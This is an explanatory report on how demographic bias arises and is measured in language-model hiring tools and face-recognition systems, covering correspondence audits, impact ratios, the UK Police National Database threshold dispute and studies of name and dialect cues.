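# Demographic bias in language-model decision systems, and why gaps between groups can exist before anyone documents them

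## What these systems do, and three ways to measure a gap between groups

A language-model decision system is software that uses the output of a language model to help decide something about a person. A language model is a program that learns to read and write from very large amounts of text. Its output may be a score, a ranking, a summary or a recommendation. An employer can use such a system to sort job applicants, a lender to read loan applications, a hospital to summarize a patient's notes, and a welfare office to prepare a claim for a caseworker. The developer builds the model or the tool around it, and the deployer is the organization that uses it on people.

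Demographic bias in these systems means that people get different outcomes depending on their race, sex, disability, age or dialect, or that the system makes more errors about some groups than others. A system can have one of these problems without the other.

### One application, start to finish

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, built a small hiring system in which every step can be inspected. They used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 applicants who had submitted both a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions.

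Speech-to-text software turns an applicant's recorded answers into a transcript. The system then combines the job requirements from the district's posting, her résumé, her transcript and a set of instructions into one text. Following the instructions, the model summarises her qualifications in prose, rates her experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5, and gives an overall hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers analysed only the overall recommendation. They asked for the summary and other ratings because a model tends to give better answers when it has to write out more of the assessment.

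Suppose the model gives an applicant a 4. Somebody must still set a threshold, the minimum score for reaching the next stage. She advances if the threshold is 4 but not if it is 5. In a working system, a recruiter would usually then read the model's summaries of the people who met the threshold and choose among them. The recruiter may never open the files of applicants who scored below it.

As far as the researchers knew, the Texas district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants. The study was a simulation using real applications, and nearly all the evidence on language models in decisions about people also comes from simulations. It is hard to establish how common the actual use is. Gaebler and colleagues describe applicant screening as the most common use of AI in human resources, but in 2024 they could only call it reasonable to assume that employers would soon screen people through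 a pipeline like theirs, if they were not doing so already. Policymakers have plainly expected similar uses elsewhere, though their rules don't show how many organisations use these systems. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on systems that make decisions about health or personal finances, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, asked for guidance on auditing AI in public benefits programmes.

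### Three gaps

A group cue is anything in the input that signals group membership: a name, a pronoun, a college, a club, a dialect. The counterfactual gap is the difference in output when only the group cues change and everything else stays the same. Write $x_i^A$ for application $i$ with the cues of group A, $x_i^B$ for the same application with the cues of group B, and $s(x)$ for the system's score. Over $n$ applications,

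$$\text{counterfactual gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(x_i^A) - s(x_i^B)\right]$$

The error-rate gap is a difference between groups in how often the system is wrong. Commercial face-analysis software had a gap of this kind, with more mistakes on darker-skinned faces. In hiring, the error that matters most to an applicant is rejection despite being qualified:

$$\text{error-rate gap} = \frac{\text{qualified people rejected in B}}{\text{all qualified people in B}} - \frac{\text{qualified people rejected in A}}{\text{all qualified people in A}}$$

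One can write the same formula for the opposite mistake, selecting people who are not qualified.

The impact ratio ignores qualifications altogether and compares how often each group gets through. If A is the group with the highest selection rate,

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selected in B} \,/\, \text{applicants in B}}{\text{selected in A} \,/\, \text{applicants in A}}$$

New York City's audit law requires employers to publish this ratio. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job-discrimination law, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" and generally doesn't treat a higher ratio that way (EEOC, 2024).

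Here is a made-up system that sits exactly on the line.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 300 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 20% | 40% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 20% |
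| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 75% |

The impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8, which just passes. Yet a qualified person in group B is twice as likely to be rejected as a qualified person in group A. An employer is most likely to notice the last row, which shows that 80% of the people selected from A and 75% of those selected from B are qualified. A manager who looks only at the new staff sees two groups of about the same quality, and doesn't see the 200 qualified people from B whom the system rejected.

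Under the EEOC guidelines, a system that passes at 0.8 can still have adverse impact if the difference between groups is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A difference of ten percentage points between two groups of a thousand is about four and a half standard errors, far more than chance would produce, so an investigator could still object to this system. Conversely, a ratio under 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made one group's applicants unusual.

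The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose group A stays the same, group B has 300 qualified and 700 unqualified applicants, and the system selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group. It now selects 240 qualified and 140 unqualified people from B, a rate of 38% compared with 50% for A. The impact ratio drops to 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule even though the error rates are the same for both groups.

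A group's selection rate equals $pt + (1-p)f$, where $p$ is the share of the group that is qualified, $t$ is the share of qualified people selected, and $f$ is the share of unqualified people selected. If two groups have the same $t$ and $f$ but different $p$, their selection rates must differ however the system is designed, unless $t = f$. In that case, the system is useless because it selects qualified and unqualified people equally often. Whether a lower $p$ reflects the applicants themselves or the way someone defined "qualified" is a separate question, and often the more important one.

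The counterfactual gap cannot be calculated from the table. It might be zero, since the system could ignore names entirely and still reject good applicants from group B, for instance because it interprets their writing style less accurately. Measuring the gap requires changing the cues and running the applications again.

### Treatment and impact in law

Two ideas in American employment law, both under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, roughly match these measures. One is disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A claimant has to show that group membership was the reason for the decision.

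Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another. An employer can defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can then respond by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. These requirements had little to do with performing the jobs and disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Court held that they were unlawful even without discriminatory intent.

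A counterfactual gap is closest to disparate treatment because the cue itself changed the score, although that change does not establish what the employer intended. The impact ratio serves as initial evidence of disparate impact, and the claimant must then tie the disparity to a specific practice. The error-rate gap does not match either legal category as clearly. The four-fifths rule does not account for who was qualified, which is why the system in the table can pass it.

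The rule may not last, because in June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers even. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. But the EEOC also planned to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines, and the National Law Review gave projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. Anyone could still compute the impact ratio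 without the rule.

### The correspondence audit

An impact ratio cannot show why two groups fare differently. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only a score of 5 as selection for their Texas applicants, women were selected more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. With the threshold at 4, the racial pattern reversed, and at 3 the groups were selected at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones would not have shown whether the model favoured some groups or some groups had stronger applicants.

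A correspondence audit separates the two by submitting applications that are identical except for group cues and comparing the responses. Social scientists have used the method to study human decision-makers for at least fifty years. A standard example is the experiment in Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004).

In 2001 and 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were far more common among Black babies or among White babies, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names that failed this check, such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but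 which many people did not identify as Black. They typically sent four résumés for each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one of each pair to carry a Black-sounding name. The four résumés differed, but because the names were assigned at random, those with Black-sounding names were on average as good as those with White-sounding names, so only the names could explain a difference in response.

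Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, an impact ratio of about 0.67. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A better résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits to their study. It measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. It used names to signal race, but some employers may have missed the signal, and many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names. It also covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, and people find work in other ways.

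In 83% of cases the employer called nobody back. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White names and 3.5% favoured the Black ones. This gap was large, but only someone who could add up thousands of responses could see it. An applicant called Lakisha who heard nothing could not tell whether her name had counted against her, because most applicants called Emily heard nothing either.

An audit is easier to run on a language model because researchers can submit the same file repeatedly under different names. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of their 801 applications, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and changed names, pronouns and other cues to match. They ran them through eight models from 2023 and 2024, all since superseded. The models generally scored the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions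 moderately higher than the White ones. Other researchers have found gaps in the opposite direction, so this result doesn't establish which group another model would favor, or which group would be favored for another job.

The same researchers illustrate a limit of this method with a hypothetical system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring. A correspondence audit that swapped names would correctly find no gap, but the system could still respond to group membership through other details in the file that reveal it. The audit also doesn't give an error rate, because it never establishes which applicants were good.

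### From existing to documented

A gap exists as soon as the system treats the groups differently or makes more errors on one of them, even if no one has measured it. In the worked example, qualified people in group B are rejected at twice the rate of qualified people in group A from the first day of use.

What someone needs to detect a gap depends on which of the three measures they use. Measuring a counterfactual gap requires only access to the system and a set of test applications. An impact ratio requires a record of who applied, who got through and which group each person belonged to. The EEOC guidelines direct employers to keep such records by race, sex and ethnic group, but the guidelines do not cover age or disability. An error-rate gap is the hardest to measure, because someone must know which rejected applicants were qualified, and an employer rarely learns how a person it turned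 away would have done.

A detectable gap stays unknown until someone looks for it, and the incentives to look are uneven. Under the guidelines, if a hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, federal agencies will not usually expect the employer to check its separate steps. A language model that screens out one group at the first step could therefore escape attention if a later step evened out the totals. The Office of Legal Counsel observes in a footnote that an employer "frequently will not know" whether a procedure has had an adverse impact until it carries out a study. The office objects that such a study makes the employer think about race, but its observation also explains how gaps can stay unknown.

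A documented gap is one that somebody has measured and reported where outsiders can read it. A gap found in a developer's internal test or described in a memo to a deployer's lawyers can be known for years and remain undocumented. Documentation also has to match the claim it is used to support. Gaebler and colleagues documented a gap in a test, which is not evidence about hiring at the Texas district, where no such system was running. If an employer does run one and has never compared the groups, we can say only that nobody has looked for a gap, because the public record would be empty whether the gap was large or zero.

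## The precedent of face detection and face recognition

The best-documented gaps of this kind come from software that analyses faces. Companies and police forces were already using it when researchers began publishing its error rates by group, and some of the differences were very large. People often cite those findings as a warning about language models. But "facial recognition" can refer to several tasks, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

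Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, and where. Face classification puts a face into a category, such as male or female. Face matching compares a face with stored photographs to establish whose it is. A passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph, while a police search may compare a suspect with millions. A matching system must detect a face before comparing it, so a failure to detect also prevents a match.

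### Detecting a face

Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested the detectors that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell as online services. They made 75 damaged copies of each of 66,662 photographs from four research datasets, using 15 kinds of damage (such as blur, digital noise and simulated snow) at five strengths. They then ran the originals and the copies, more than five million images in total, through the three services.

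The datasets did not mark where the faces were, so the researchers treated the number of faces a service found in the clean photograph as correct. If it found a different number in a damaged copy, that counted as an error:

$$\text{mean relative error} = \frac{\text{damaged copies with a changed face count}}{\text{all damaged copies}}$$

This measures how easily damage to an image disrupts a detector. It is a poor guide to performance on good photographs, on which the services made errors well under 1% of the time. To check the shortcut, the researchers marked the faces in 772 images by hand and found that their measure closely tracked a stricter one.

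The skin-type result comes from one dataset, a collection of videos of actors that Facebook released in 2021. Raters had graded each actor on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale of skin types from dermatology. The error was 8.5% for the three lighter types and 9.7% for the three darker ones, a relative increase of about 14%. Among men aged roughly 19 to 45, the relative increase was about 35%. Errors were more common for older people in every dataset and for men in three of the four, whereas researchers have generally found more errors for women in classification and matching.

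*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added three academic detectors and switched to a measure that also accounts for where the detector places each face. The detectors again did worse on the same groups. The commercial detectors performed better overall on damaged images, but their gaps between groups were generally no smaller than those of the academic models, which had been built without any attention to fairness. The companies' public commitments to equal treatment had made no visible difference on this task.

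### Classifying a face

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made the subject famous. It tested software that labels a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two standard collections of test photographs and found that about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. They then built a more balanced collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and used it to test three commercial classifiers, including Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii.

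| Share of faces given the wrong sex | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

An error rate of about 35% is very bad when there are only two labels, since random guessing would be wrong half the time. The overall figures give little sign of this problem. Comparing results by skin type alone or by sex alone would not have shown its full extent either, because Face++ made almost no errors on darker-skinned men.

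Most of the darker-skinned politicians came from African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned ones from Nordic parliaments, so differences in official photography could have contributed to the pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at the South African portraits separately, and they found the same pattern.

All three companies updated their products within a year, according to Dooley and colleagues' account of a follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini. The audit also tested Amazon's software, which the original study had left out, and found that it misclassified the sex of about 31% of darker-skinned women.

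These numbers measure how often software misclassifies a person's sex, not how often it misidentifies the person. Software that labels a woman as a man may still match her to her own passport photograph. *Gender Shades* is therefore weak evidence about how often a police search picks out the wrong person.

### Matching a face to a person

Face-matching software can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, which might hold up a traveller at a passport gate. A false positive is a match between two different people, which might make an innocent person a suspect.

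The largest study of both is *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, taken from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False negative rates usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates varied by a factor of ten or even a hundred for many algorithms. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, repeats that range and warns that a low overall error rate can hide such differences.

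In the application photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than for men. But the algorithms varied widely, and a few of the most accurate showed almost no difference between groups when searching a large database.

NIST has continued to test new algorithms, and overall accuracy has improved. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) relays a recent figure from the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* that appears to come from those tests. In March 2025, the best-performing system's false-positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio compares one of the worst-served groups with one of the best-served,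 so the gap between most pairs of groups will be smaller, and 358 times a very small rate can still be a small rate. Even so, it shows that an algorithm can lead on average accuracy while its errors remain very unevenly spread across groups.

### Where the errors come from

The usual explanation is that systems trained mostly on light-skinned faces learn less about how to tell darker-skinned people apart. This is plausible but hard to test, because companies seldom disclose their training data. Dooley and colleagues had no such information about the commercial detectors and did not try to establish causes. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the 2019 NIST study, in which most algorithms had high false-positive rates for East Asian faces but a number of those developed in China did not. Their developers presumably had more East Asian photographs to train on. Even if the difference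 has another cause, these exceptions show that the high rates elsewhere are not an unavoidable result of the faces themselves.

Lighting and exposure also matter, because a camera that sets its exposure for a bright background or a pale face records less detail in dark skin. In a 2019 evaluation of eleven commercial systems, Cynthia Cook and colleagues found that darker skin was associated with lower similarity scores between two images of the same person, and that the size of the effect depended heavily on which system took the picture.

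In the face-detection study, dim light raised the error from 7.8% to 12.5%, a much bigger difference than the one between skin types. But it did not widen the gap between skin types: the odds of an error were 1.09 times as high for darker skin as for lighter skin in bright light, and 1.03 times as high in dim light. Both ratios are smaller than the ratio for the whole dataset. That could happen if the darker-skinned actors were filmed in dim light more often, although age and sex might also explain some of the difference.

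Bad photographs explain missed matches better than they explain false matches. NIST found large gaps between groups in false matches even with good-quality application photographs. A third cause, the use of one threshold for everyone, matters more here.

Matching software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and whoever runs it chooses the score that counts as a match. Suppose that two different people from the same group score above the threshold with probability $q$. If the comparisons are independent, a search against $N$ photographs of people from that group returns at least one false match with probability

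$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If $q$ is 1 in 10 million for one group and 35 in 10 million for another, a search of 30,000 photographs has a 0.3% chance of producing a false match for the first group and about a 10% chance for the second. Comparing a few thousand pairs of photographs would not reveal this difference in $q$. An operator could set a separate threshold for each group, but would first have to decide which group an unknown face belonged to, and would then be deliberately treating people differently by race.

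### The Police National Database

UK police learned of such a gap in the face search software of the Police National Database (PND) and had to choose a threshold. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software looks for similar faces among some 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the department added face search in 2013. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, say forces have had it since 2014.

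In 2017 the biometrics commissioner, Paul Wiles, warned that the uneven quality of custody photographs created a risk of "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The Home Office upgraded the software in 2021 to an algorithm from Cognitec. Its own tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, while working to increase the number of searches.

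Police chiefs learned the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the decision because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained show that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said the ICO had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing". The Home Office had signs of a gap by 2022, and police chiefs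 had known about it for more than a year, but the gap was not documented until December 2025. Police forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024.

#### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, with some police cadets. The laboratory searched for matches to their photographs in a collection of about 180,000 custody images, divided evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and White people. The collection held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any match above the threshold was therefore false.

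With no threshold at all, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The trouble began when the person was not in the collection:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
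| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The much-quoted figures are those at the 0.80 setting. They support the claim that false positives were a hundred times as common for Asian people as for White people. That ratio is imprecise because the 0.04% rate for White volunteers represents about one false match among all their searches, and one more would have roughly halved the ratio. The gap itself is still far too large to be explained by chance. Rates also differed sharply within a group, with Black men having a false-positive rate of only 0.4% at the same setting.

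At the strict threshold of 0.90, the differences between groups shifted from false matches to missed ones. There were no false positives, but the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for White volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

The Home Office has declined to say which threshold police use, but it states in its summary that when a person is in the database, the software finds them more than 99% of the time at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps in false positives are large. In the same summary, the Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

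On these figures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes most of the false positives and loses fewer than two correct matches in a hundred. Yet police lost three-quarters of their possible matches when they raised the threshold. Image quality may be part of the reason. The laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, and a blurred still from a security camera will score lower even against the right person. But some of the lost matches must have been false. At a threshold of 0.70, the software returned somebody in about a third of searches for people who weren't there. The 56% and 14% figures count possible matches, right or wrong, so they can't show how many useful leads police lost at the higher threshold.

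The laboratory's collection was also about a hundredth the size of the real one and far more balanced, so its percentages are not estimates of how often real searches go wrong.

#### Who bears the errors

A false match harms somebody in the database who looks like the person police want. The person wrongly matched is usually of the same race and sex as the person in the search image, so which groups are harmed depends partly on whom police search for. The laboratory reweighted its results to match arrest figures, in which Black women were about 1% of people arrested and White men about 69%. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women then made up 9% of the people the software wrongly ranked first, and White men 29%. If police searched equally often for each group, Black women's share would be 37%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of faces police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

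All this evidence comes from a test. Officers are supposed to examine every match and look for other evidence before they act, but the laboratory did not study how well they do this. Up to November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches. But early in 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton, over a burglary in a city he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that software police use nationally had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. The case shows that human review can fail, though one case doesn't establish a difference in wrongful-arrest rates between groups.

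The police inspectorate reached a similar view in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, some investigators did not know that a match was a lead and not evidence, and a few had relied on matches too heavily. Critics complained that police do not always log their searches. Without those records, nobody can calculate how often searches lead officers to the wrong person, or whether that happens more often to some groups.

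#### The replacement

By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a new algorithm from IDEMIA. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says that the new algorithm has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant demographic variation. "No significant variation" means that the test could not distinguish any difference from chance. The old algorithm also met that standard for false positives at 0.85, where the rates were 0.0% for White, 0.2% for Asian and 0.6% for Black volunteers. A few hundred volunteers are too few to rule out gaps of that size.

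A better algorithm can also be run at a setting that produces significant bias. In its March 2026 letter *Facial Recognition Technology*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether police would have to keep to the settings without significant bias. The committee also asked how many wrongful arrests had followed a false match, and when the new algorithm would be fully in place, since a minister had said only that forces would pilot it.

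The inspectors still found bias in November, including a greater tendency to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to CaraComp, they counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,000 searches a month, close to the Home Office's figure for the PND. If the two shares are comparable, 74% is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold, which suggests that police had not returned to that threshold. The government now plans a law to govern the technology and an independent body with power to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

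### How far the comparison with language models goes

Some of this applies fairly directly to language models, which also learn from data that covers some groups better than others. An average can hide a hiring tool's poor performance for one group, as it did in the PND test, where the overall false-positive rate was 2.7% but the rate was 9.9% for Black women and zero for White men. Organisations may again adopt a system first and measure its errors later, if at all.

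The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid is an example of that order in private business. Its stores used face matching to flag suspected shoplifters, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the regulators cited inadequate safeguards before deployment and higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. For language models, evidence of such gaps in actual use is the scarcest kind.

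The comparison with face recognition is weaker where a language model's decision has no right answer to check against. The National Physical Laboratory knew who its volunteers were, so it could mark every match as right or wrong. A model's rating of 4 out of 5 for someone applying for a teaching job can't be marked the same way, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. The face studies are a better guide to language-model tasks with answers that can be checked, such as transcribing speech or reporting what a medical record contains.

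The direction of the gap is also less predictable in language models than in face matching. Face matching has repeatedly produced more false positives for Black people than for White people. There are exceptions, such as the results for Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces, and the direction can depend on what is measured. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe a live camera system that was more likely to identify Black people than others, whereas the PND software at its strictest setting was less likely to find them. Still, someone testing a new face matcher has a good idea of where to look first. Hiring studies of language models have found gaps in favour of women and minorities as well as against them. A tester who looks only for the expected disadvantage could miss a gap in the other direction, and averaging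 across several jobs could hide real gaps that run in opposite directions.

Police could shrink the PND gap by changing one threshold, even if they disliked the result. An employer can also change the threshold on a model's hiring scores, but has no threshold to change when the model's written summaries describe one applicant more warmly than another.

The correspondence audit has no close equivalent for faces, because a photograph altered to change a person's race no longer shows the same person. Face research therefore mostly reports gaps in error rates, while studies of language models in hiring have mostly measured counterfactual gaps.

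## How a model infers a person's group from text

A language model may infer a person's race, sex and age from a job application that states none of them, because applications contain many details that are more common in one group than in another.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict which words come next. In the text it learned from, "Emily" appears near "she" far more often than near "he", so the name alone produces activations that resemble those for other text about women. The model learns this association as part of learning to predict text, without anyone programming it in, and would be worse at writing ordinary sentences without it.

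Researchers can test whether a model has inferred a person's group by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the group from the model's activations. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote artificial conversations containing stereotypical cues and found that models inferred the user's group from them. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information it detects. But when the researchers adjusted the activations to match the stated identity, the effect of the stereotype shrank, so the inference must have been influencing the answers. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a cue such as a mention of Kwanzaa shifts the activations, and that this shift tracks the change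 in the model's recommendations.

### The kinds of cue

| Cue | Example | What else it can signal |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Emily, Lakisha | Class, age, country of birth |
| Honorific and pronouns | Mrs., she/her | Marital status |
| Clubs, colleges, volunteering and languages | A society for Black engineers; fluent Malay | Skills that a job may need |
| Self-description | "Empathetic", "decisive" | The kind of work a person does |
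| Dialect | "I be so happy" | Region, formality |

Some of these cues are much stronger than others. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, a record of earlier conversations or an explicit statement. They also asked the models to guess the user's race and allowed "unknown" as an answer.

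When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99.3% of the time. The rate was between 9% and 36% for distinctively Black names, depending on the list of names, about 10% for African American English, and under 2% for earlier conversations with Black users. The low rates may partly reflect the model's tendency to avoid guessing a stranger's race.

A cue can also change a model's answers when the model doesn't identify the user's group. OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. OLMo 2 may have been responding to the grammar alone.

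### Separating the name from the wording

A real résumé contains several of these cues at once. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection and completed each in twelve versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve had the same work history, education and skills, but they differed in the name and honorific, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and a few words of self-description. For example, one candidate was described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager" when named Mrs. Emily Walker, and as a "technical" professional and "technical lead" when named Mr. Ryan Allen.

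Five models estimated a salary for every version, once with instructions to act as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences by race were less consistent. With the recruiter instructions, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were statistically significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

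To find out which cue produced the gap between men and women, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and crossed the cues. Some versions now had a man's name, honorific and pronouns above the wording written for women, and others had the reverse. The effect of the name line and the effect of the wording then add up to the whole gap. These are the results for the recruiter role:

| Change in estimated salary | Male name line | Male-coded wording | Both |
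|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

When the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. For the senior role, the name line had a detectable effect only in Llama, while the wording raised the estimate in all four models.

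The name line produces a counterfactual gap in the strict sense, because a woman loses money for being identified as a woman. The wording would lower a man's pay just as much if he called himself empathetic, so it creates a gap between the sexes only if women describe themselves that way more often, or if other people describe them that way more often. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that letters of recommendation describe women in warmer and less forceful terms than men. But a language model generated most of the phrases in their experiment, and no human raters checked them. Some of the phrases could also be fair evidence about pay, since a technical lead may well earn more than a people manager.

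The models are also old. The crossed experiment excluded GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had retired it. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the Llama and Mistral models are small. The study shows that these cues can change a salary estimate, but the 1% to 3% figure may not hold for the models that employers can buy at the end of 2026.

### Dialect

Dialect differs from the other cues because it affects everything a person writes. In the best-known experiment on it, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. A model reads either a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", or its standard English equivalent ("I am so happy when I wake up"). The model then makes a judgement about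 the writer, whose race the prompt never mentions.

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted writers of African American English 68.7% of the time and writers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the prompt said the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for writers of African American English and 22.8% for writers of standard English. These figures show that dialect alone could change a decision, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court decides a case on one tweet. The researchers also tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard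 writing could not explain the result.

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favourable adjectives, but they associated only unfavourable adjectives with African American English.

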